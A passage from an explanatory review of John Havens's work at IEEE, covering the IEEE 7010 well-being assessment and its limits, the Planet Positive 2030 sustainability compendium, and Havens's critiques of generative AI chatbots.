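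*A Short Review of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE)* (Musikanski, 2020) describes how the initiative held an event at the European Parliament in Brussels in 2017 on the triple bottom line as a test for AI. The event inspired the well-being chapter, and the two together inspired IEEE 7010. Musikanski was there for all of this, as co-chair of the well-being committee with Havens. She doesn't credit him by name in the review, but he was running the initiative at the time, and her complaint about "single-bottom line metrics focused on exponential growth" could have come from one of his talks.

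The first draft of EAD already had well-being in its subtitle in December 2016, so the event can't be the idea's only origin. By then Havens had been arguing for well-being measures for four years, so well-being is one of the easier ideas to trace to him, though Musikanski had worked on it independently at The Happiness Initiative.

### How a well-being assessment works

Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, set out the procedure. Musikanski and Havens were the other two authors, and all four had belonged to the standard's working group. The standard defines well-being broadly, as lasting physical, mental and social flourishing in a healthy natural environment, with people's economic needs met. It sorts the indicators into twelve domains:

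- affect (everyday feelings), satisfaction with life, and psychological well-being
- health, education, work and the economy
- community, culture, government and human settlements
- the environment

The standard places human rights under its government domain. It offers sample indicators from established surveys for each domain, so a company doesn't have to invent its own.

Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, imagine a company that might use such a process. It is developing an AI assistant that suggests games, stories and online content to parents of young children. The company hopes to help disadvantaged families in particular, but worries that parents will spend less time with their children or that the children will become addicted to screens. Havrda and Rakova don't give results for this product, but an assessment under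 IEEE 7010 might go like this:

1. **Analysis and consultation.** The company writes down what the assistant does, what need it meets, who will use it, who else it could affect, and what good or harm is likely. It then interviews parents, nursery staff and local groups to find out what it has missed.
2. **A dashboard of indicators.** The company chooses measures such as parents' satisfaction with life and the time they spend reading with their children. For each one it records the source, the domain, the reason for choosing it and any changes to the wording.
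3. **Data collection.** Before the launch, the company surveys families who will get the assistant and similar families who won't. It surveys both groups again at planned intervals.
4. **Analysis and improvement.** Suppose that reading time falls from 30 minutes a day to 24 among families with the assistant, and from 30 to 28 among the others. The assistant then probably accounts for four of the six lost minutes, and the company could make it suggest fewer videos and more books.
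5. **Repetition.** The company improves the indicators and the survey, goes through the process again, and can report the results to users and others.

The fourth step is the standard's least demanding. It doesn't specify which results should stop a launch, because Schiff and colleagues think the response depends on the product and the organisation. A company could find that its product makes people's lives worse, make a small change and still say it had followed the procedure.

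### Can a company tell what its product caused?

People's well-being depends on their health, their marriage, their job and much else, so the effect of one product is hard to isolate. Schiff and colleagues agree but argue that companies should improve the assessments rather than abandon them. Havrda and Rakova recommend borrowing methods from the evaluation of public policy, such as introducing a product in only one of two similar regions, or giving a new feature to one group of users but not another.

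A comparison group helps only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. If the parents who chose the assistant were also the ones whose jobs were getting busier, those four minutes might have nothing to do with it. Assigning families at random solves this problem but leaves a problem of size. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect by the usual statistical standard, each group needs roughly

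n = 16σ²/δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation (how widely answers vary from person to person) and δ is the average change caused by the product. On a satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, σ is often around 2. If an app changes satisfaction by 0.05 points, the company needs about 25,600 people in each group. A large platform could manage that easily, but a start-up couldn't. Reading time is easier to study because the assistant affects it more directly, but it says less about how well a family's life is going.

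Comparing workers who use AI tools with workers who don't will miss some effects. If the tools push down pay across a whole trade, both groups lose, and the difference between them stays at zero. This is a serious gap because Havens's argument began with job losses. *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (VanderWeele and Teubner, 2026) calls for randomised trials of how AI products affect people's flourishing, but it treats redundancy among workers separately, as something to consider before a product is built.

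Companies might also manipulate the measures. Havrda and Rakova concede that metrics encourage gaming, and say that indicators should be only one tool among several. Burger and colleagues' complaint about politicians and dashboards also applies here, because IEEE 7010 lets the company choose its own indicators. The company has to explain each choice and consult outsiders, which makes it harder but not impossible to choose flattering ones.

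### Who would make a company do it?

Marc Böhlen, from EAD's own well-being group, told Matthew Linares in openDemocracy's *Industry standards won't give artificial intelligence a conscience* that he supported the project's goals but thought the organisers were rushing to be first. He spoke before IEEE had finished the First Edition.

Böhlen used the draft's example of a care robot with a button marked "why did you do that?". The robot could satisfy the recommendation by answering that it had followed its program, which would help nobody. He expected the impact checklists to have the same problem, because a company can tick the box for transparency "in a cheap way or a deep way". At worst, he thought, a seal of approval would help careless companies sell questionable products. He also thought the attention to including every voice concealed a lack of disagreement about the goal of getting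 AI to market.

IEEE 7010 partly addresses the point about checklists. It includes checklists, but it also recommends collecting data from real users over time, which is harder to fake than a ticked box. It doesn't address the point about enforcement, because it is a "recommended practice", which describes what organisations should do, whereas a full IEEE standard describes what they must do to comply. IEEE still called the draft a standard in October 2019 but had changed this by January 2020. Schiff and colleagues attribute the weaker status to how little anyone then knew about measuring AI's effects, which seems fair.

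*AI governance by human rights centered design* also criticizes AI ethics initiatives in general for lacking enforcement, and finds almost no discussion of it in them. The usual reply is that outside pressure can get companies to follow voluntary standards. Schiff and colleagues say that following a standard can show good faith and reduce a company's liability, and that governments sometimes consider standards when they award contracts or grants. Schiff and colleagues recommend that governments do this with IEEE 7010. Havrda and Rakova add that companies have reputations to protect, and suggest that a trusted public or non-profit body could run the tests for them.

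There is little sign that what these replies describe has happened. Schiff and colleagues reported in 2020 that there were no case studies of the standard in use. Rakova (2020), in *A call for a critical look at the metrics for success*, thought the standard could produce new insights if people applied it in particular settings and shared what they learned. Since then, the OECD has included IEEE 7010 in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and IEEE lists it as active and offers the text through its free-access programme. These listings don't show that companies use it, and no company appears to have published a full assessment. Some may have done one privately, since the standard doesn't oblige them to publish. Still, the lack of a well-known example after six years suggests that few companies saw a reason to try, as one would expect from Havens's own account of business incentives.

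### The Flourishing Initiative

IEEE is continuing the work through its *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, a volunteer programme open to non-members. The initiative names IEEE 7010 and the EAD chapter as its foundations. It probably grew out of an earlier group on AI and well-being, since IEEE uses the same web address for both. Schiff and colleagues mentioned that group in the October 2020 version of their paper, describing it as recently formed.

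"Flourishing" means much the same as "well-being" did in IEEE 7010, but with more emphasis on the social and natural systems that people depend on. The programme plans to produce guides for engineers, recommended indicators, workshops and proposals for extending the standard. It also invites organisations to run pilot projects, which could provide the case studies that IEEE 7010 has lacked.

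## What has Havens argued about the planet and generative AI?

By March 2022 Havens had moved from AI ethics to sustainability at IEEE. His earlier work had already connected the two. He had long wanted companies to answer for their effects on the planet, and IEEE 7010 treated the environment as part of well-being. His new programme, Planet Positive 2030, is based on the same idea, that people can't live well for long if the climate and the ecosystems around them are failing.

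Planet Positive 2030, chaired by Maike Luiken, is a volunteer programme under IEEE SA, like the AI initiative. Havens has worked on it as IEEE staff, first as sustainability practice lead and later as the programme's global director. Its main publication is IEEE's *Strong Sustainability by Design*, a compendium of problems and recommendations released as a draft in June 2023 and in final form in November 2024. The stated goal is to cut greenhouse gas emissions to half their 2005 level by 2030, while ecosystems regenerate and the world gets well on the way to net zero by 2050.

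The contributors call their goals "impossible", in quotation marks. Global emissions are higher now than in 2005, so they would have to more than halve in the four years that remain, falling by at least 16 per cent every year. In 2020, when lockdowns closed much of the world economy, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 5 per cent. The goal makes more sense as a way to get engineers thinking, and IEEE describes it as a "scenario-based challenge".

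### The price of a forest

Weak sustainability requires only that the combined value of natural wealth and everything people have made doesn't fall. If a country fells a forest, sells the timber and spends the money on a railway, it has lost nothing by this standard as long as the railway is worth as much as the forest was.

Strong sustainability requires that N doesn't fall, whatever happens to M. The forest held soil on the hillside, stored carbon and sheltered animals, and a railway does none of this. If a species died out with the forest, money can't bring it back.

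IEEE's version is a little softer. It would "severely" restrict replacing nature with manufactured goods, without ruling it out or giving a number. It's still stricter than the triple bottom line Havens had argued for, which would let a company accept a polluted river in return for enough jobs and income. Under strong sustainability, the company has to seek its profit within limits set by the river's health.

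### What the economics and metrics committees want

In IEEE's chapter on economics and regulation, the committee argues that prices often leave out environmental damage. A factory that pollutes a river usually doesn't pay for the damage, so its goods are too cheap and people buy too many of them. Charging for the damage would help, but it would also make industry more expensive for poor countries, even though rich countries built theirs without paying for the damage. The committee therefore wants rich countries to share technology with poorer ones. It would give financial incentives only to companies that actively improve things, and would redefine growth to include environmental gains.

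Putting a price on nature isn't enough to achieve strong sustainability. A developer with enough money can still pay for a forest and cut it down, so pricing improves the accounting but remains a form of weak sustainability. Limits have to come from rules that nobody can pay to avoid, and the committee recommends some, including bans on harmful activities and environmental rights in national constitutions.

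The committee also hopes that technology can replace mass consumption with "smart consumption". In its example, someone sits in one room of a house with every light on. A system that switches off the lights in the other rooms saves electricity without making the person less comfortable. The example is sound, but such savings often shrink because people use more of whatever becomes cheaper, which economists call the rebound effect. Manfred Bürger, a retired nuclear safety physicist, made this objection to the draft in IEEE's *Feedback for Strong Sustainability by Design* (2023). He pointed out that car engines became more efficient, but cars also became more powerful and traffic grew, so total fuel use went up.

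Bürger thought the same problem applied to self-driving cars, and preferred public transport and fewer cars. This directly challenges Havens's hope that self-driving cars would let cities turn car parks into green space.

The metrics committee's chapter is closer to Havens's earlier work. It begins with the adage that "what gets measured gets managed", which is also the basis of his case against relying on GDP. The committee wants organisations to use metrics to find out whether they are achieving what they value, and to worry less about compliance targets, which is roughly values tracking for companies. IEEE credits Havens as the chapter's technical editor, so he may have helped with the wording, but the idea is common enough that it could have come from others.

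The committee says that standards for measuring an AI system's use of energy, water and materials are often missing. A full assessment would also have to include indirect effects. For example, software that finds shorter routes for delivery vans saves fuel on each trip, but if deliveries get cheaper, people may order more of them.

In its vision of 2030, the committee measures success by the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, but existing indicators are a weak basis for doing so. *Strong sustainability and the environmental dimension of the Sustainable Development Goals*, a study of the indicators used by the UN, Eurostat, the OECD and a network of researchers, found that most environmental indicators have no scientific threshold. A country can report how many tonnes of fish it landed, for instance, without showing whether enough fish are left to breed. Strong sustainability depends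 on knowing where such limits lie, so a country could do well on these indicators without meeting the standard for which the compendium is named.

### Who wrote it, and what did the public change?

At least 170 people from about thirty countries contributed to the compendium, which is neither a standard nor an official position of IEEE. Luiken was editor in chief. Havens helped run the project and edit part of the text, but the recommendations on economics are other people's work. Navroop Sahdev and Kashyap Kompella led the economics committee, whose list of members doesn't include Havens, and Deborah Hagar and Jozsef Veress led the metrics committee.

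About 25 individuals and organisations commented on the draft. Some of their requests are easy to find in the final text:

- The Lemelson Foundation and two partners asked IEEE to add academic institutions to the first guiding principle, on responsible leadership. Another commenter asked for governments. The final heading names both, although the explanation under it leaves governments out of the list of those whose responsibilities should grow.
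- The same group wanted engineering education among the problems in nearly every chapter. The final list for rivers and lakes includes it, but most of the others don't.
- The authors dropped the word "candidate" from their recommendations, and removed the blank spaces in which the draft had invited technical suggestions. They also gave more attention to the circular economy, in which people reuse materials instead of throwing them away.

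The most serious criticism had less effect. Michele Chilanti, an engineer who read the chapter on towns and cities, asked what each recommendation would achieve, what it would cost and how long it would take. Chilanti thought a few achievable "big hitters" would do more good than a dozen proposals per section, and worried that talk of humanity giving up competition would put people off. Bürger agreed with the vision but found it vague about how to get there. The recommendations on growth and incentives in the final economics chapter still have no costs, dates or estimated effects, which makes it hard for a government with a limited budget to know where to start.

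IEEE also hoped that the compendium would lead to standards. The 2023 draft mentioned a P7800 series alongside standards for power and communications technology. By November 2024 the only example was P7800, a recommended practice on how professionals should deal with sustainability and climate change in their work. It was still unfinished then, and like IEEE 7010 it would be voluntary.

### Is all use of generative AI irresponsible?

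The compendium is hopeful about AI and says people could and should use it to increase well-being and save resources. Havens's own view of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, is much harsher. In *Faith, Love, and AI with John Havens*, a two-part interview on the Beauty at Work podcast in 2025, he told the sociologist Brandon Vaidyanathan that "all use of GenAI, any GenAI, is irresponsible". He was speaking for himself, not for IEEE, and he admitted that he used ChatGPT once in a while.

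Many of his reasons come from his older arguments about data. Developers trained their systems on people's work without asking. Havens, an author and Screen Actors Guild member, believes his own books were among the material. He finds it ludicrous to call this "fair use", the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He also thinks that people who write with a chatbot gradually lose track of which words are theirs, and can't credit the original authors because nobody knows who they were. And he objects that these systems are too broad to test properly.

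Havens's most interesting argument is about chatbot design. When the lights go down in a theatre, the audience knows that a performance is starting and that what they will see isn't real. A new chatbot user gets a white page and a friendly "How may I help you today?". Havens calls this manipulation, because the designers know that people respond to a machine that talks like a person. He wants them to explain this on the first screen and to stop the chatbot from calling itself "I". He doesn't think a line at the bottom of the page about possible mistakes is enough.

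Vaidyanathan asked whether having the system speak of itself in the third person would solve the problem. Havens replied that chatbots usually slip back into "I" or "we" within two prompts. That was a complaint about a product flaw that a developer could fix.

The same is true of much of his case. Most of these objections would not apply to a small model that was trained on licensed text, runs on the user's own computer and never poses as a person. Havens allows for such exceptions when he says that someone would have to show, to his satisfaction and that of the people he respects in the field, how they were being responsible. So "all use" is an overstatement, but he makes a good argument that developers should have to justify what they do.

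He also says that telling people they don't have to use these tools is like telling them they don't have to use the internet. If that's right, the charge of irresponsibility fits the companies better than the users, since people deserve less blame for something they can't realistically avoid.

Other people who share Havens's worries don't go as far. He was one of twenty contributors to Imagining the Digital Future's *Heart & Soul*, a collection of essays about staying human as AI spreads. Another contributor, Marina Cortês, a professor at the University of Lisbon's astrophysics institute, suggests treating chatbots as powerful search tools, remembering that they aren't alive and spending less time on screens. Julia Freeland Fisher, who studies human connection at the Clayton Christensen Institute, sees profound risks but blames a society that neglects relationships and leaves lonely people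 to solve the problem alone, rather than the technology itself. If she's right, giving up chatbots wouldn't end their loneliness.

Havens hardly mentions the environment in his objections to generative AI, saying only that they apply "before we get into energy and water". This is odd for the director of a programme about the planet, and it leaves his two subjects less connected than they could be. The lack of measurements, which the metrics committee complained about, may partly explain the omission, but Havens doesn't give that reason.

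### Grief, care and faith

They do share the idea of relationality, which is roughly that people exist through their ties to one another and to nature. In an article for Sustainable Brands, Havens quotes an account of personhood that links humans, nature and the spiritual. He argues that being relational is hard because we undervalue what passes between two people when they share "information, emotions and ourselves". The compendium's chapter on human wisdom has a similar theme and expresses regret that so few people know the African philosophy of Ubuntu, often put as "I am because we are".

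Havens applies this to chatbots that imitate the dead. He told Beauty at Work that such a chatbot copies aspects of a person and gets things wrong, so the mourner ends up with something new that isn't the parent they lost. He thinks using one may only postpone grief they will have to face anyway. Havens filmed his father telling stories five months before he died. For years he found the recordings very hard to watch, but now he can smile at them through tears.

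The comparison is good because the recordings contain only what his father really said, while a chatbot would generate statements he never made. But Havens doesn't claim to know what is right for everyone. He mentions Japanese animism and indigenous traditions in which it is normal for an object to have a spirit, and says he feels like a jerk when he warns someone who is happy with such a chatbot about who is collecting their data.

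*Human-AI Relationality Is Already Here*, a forum post, takes the opposite view, that exchanges with language models can already be mutual, with the AI as both student and teacher. It compares these exchanges to a dance and distinguishes them from romance with a simulated character, though it suggests even that might have some therapeutic value. People's reports of such exchanges are good evidence that they find them rewarding but weak evidence that anything in the machine takes part, and Havens's objection is mostly about whether anything does. His claim that heavy use of some chatbots tends to increase isolation also needs support, since he cites no study and lonely people may simply use chatbots more.

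Havens connects his argument about care to GDP, which leaves out unpaid caregiving. He thinks technology companies make a similar omission. For example, they put generative AI into classrooms, and he doubts that anyone gave teachers money to test it or showed them how. He says, "No marketing funnel ends in abstinence", meaning that a business built on advertising will never advise people to use its product less.

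Havens, who is a Christian, thinks religious communities can raise the questions about love and care that businesses leave out. They also help people who lose a job or a marriage. But he doesn't assume they will handle AI well. At a Christian technology event in Dallas, he was shocked by how many developers showed chatbots that introduced themselves as Abraham or even Jesus. He says these developers knew little about data or disclosure. His point about "I" is strongest here, because a believer may treat such a chatbot as a real authority.

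Havens calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most things a person can, "a faith-based belief". He argues that nobody agrees on what it is and that its promoters keep changing the date they expect it to arrive. He adds that talk of AGI makes people afraid of losing their jobs, while nobody has arranged to pay them if they do. The vague definition does make predictions about AGI hard to check, but it is little evidence of how capable AI will become. People can measure AI's capabilities task by task without using the term.

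Havens is least convincing on the motives of AI's leaders. He says many are utilitarians who would accept the loss of billions of lives for a future of minds in machines, and he calls this eugenics. Utilitarians judge actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, so most would consider those deaths a catastrophe. Some people do give enormous weight to future digital minds, but they are a much smaller group than utilitarians as a whole.

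### What IEEE has said

None of this is IEEE policy. The initiative's communiqué on generative AI dates from June 2023, more than a year after Havens most likely stopped being its executive director. There is no good evidence that he wrote the communiqué or led the work on it, or that he led Global Initiative 2.0.

Havens has a clearer connection to an IEEE paper on well-being metrics, *Prioritizing People and Planet as the Metrics for Responsible AI*, whose title could be a summary of his views. He recommended the paper to Beauty at Work's listeners and said he was proud of the work, but he didn't say what part he had played in it and may not have written any of it.

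Global Initiative 2.0 has a "Safety First Principle". The first three principles of *Ethically Aligned Design* were human rights, well-being and data agency, and the last two were Havens's own subjects. The new wording suggests a shift towards preventing harm. IEEE's work on well-being continues in the separate Flourishing Initiative.
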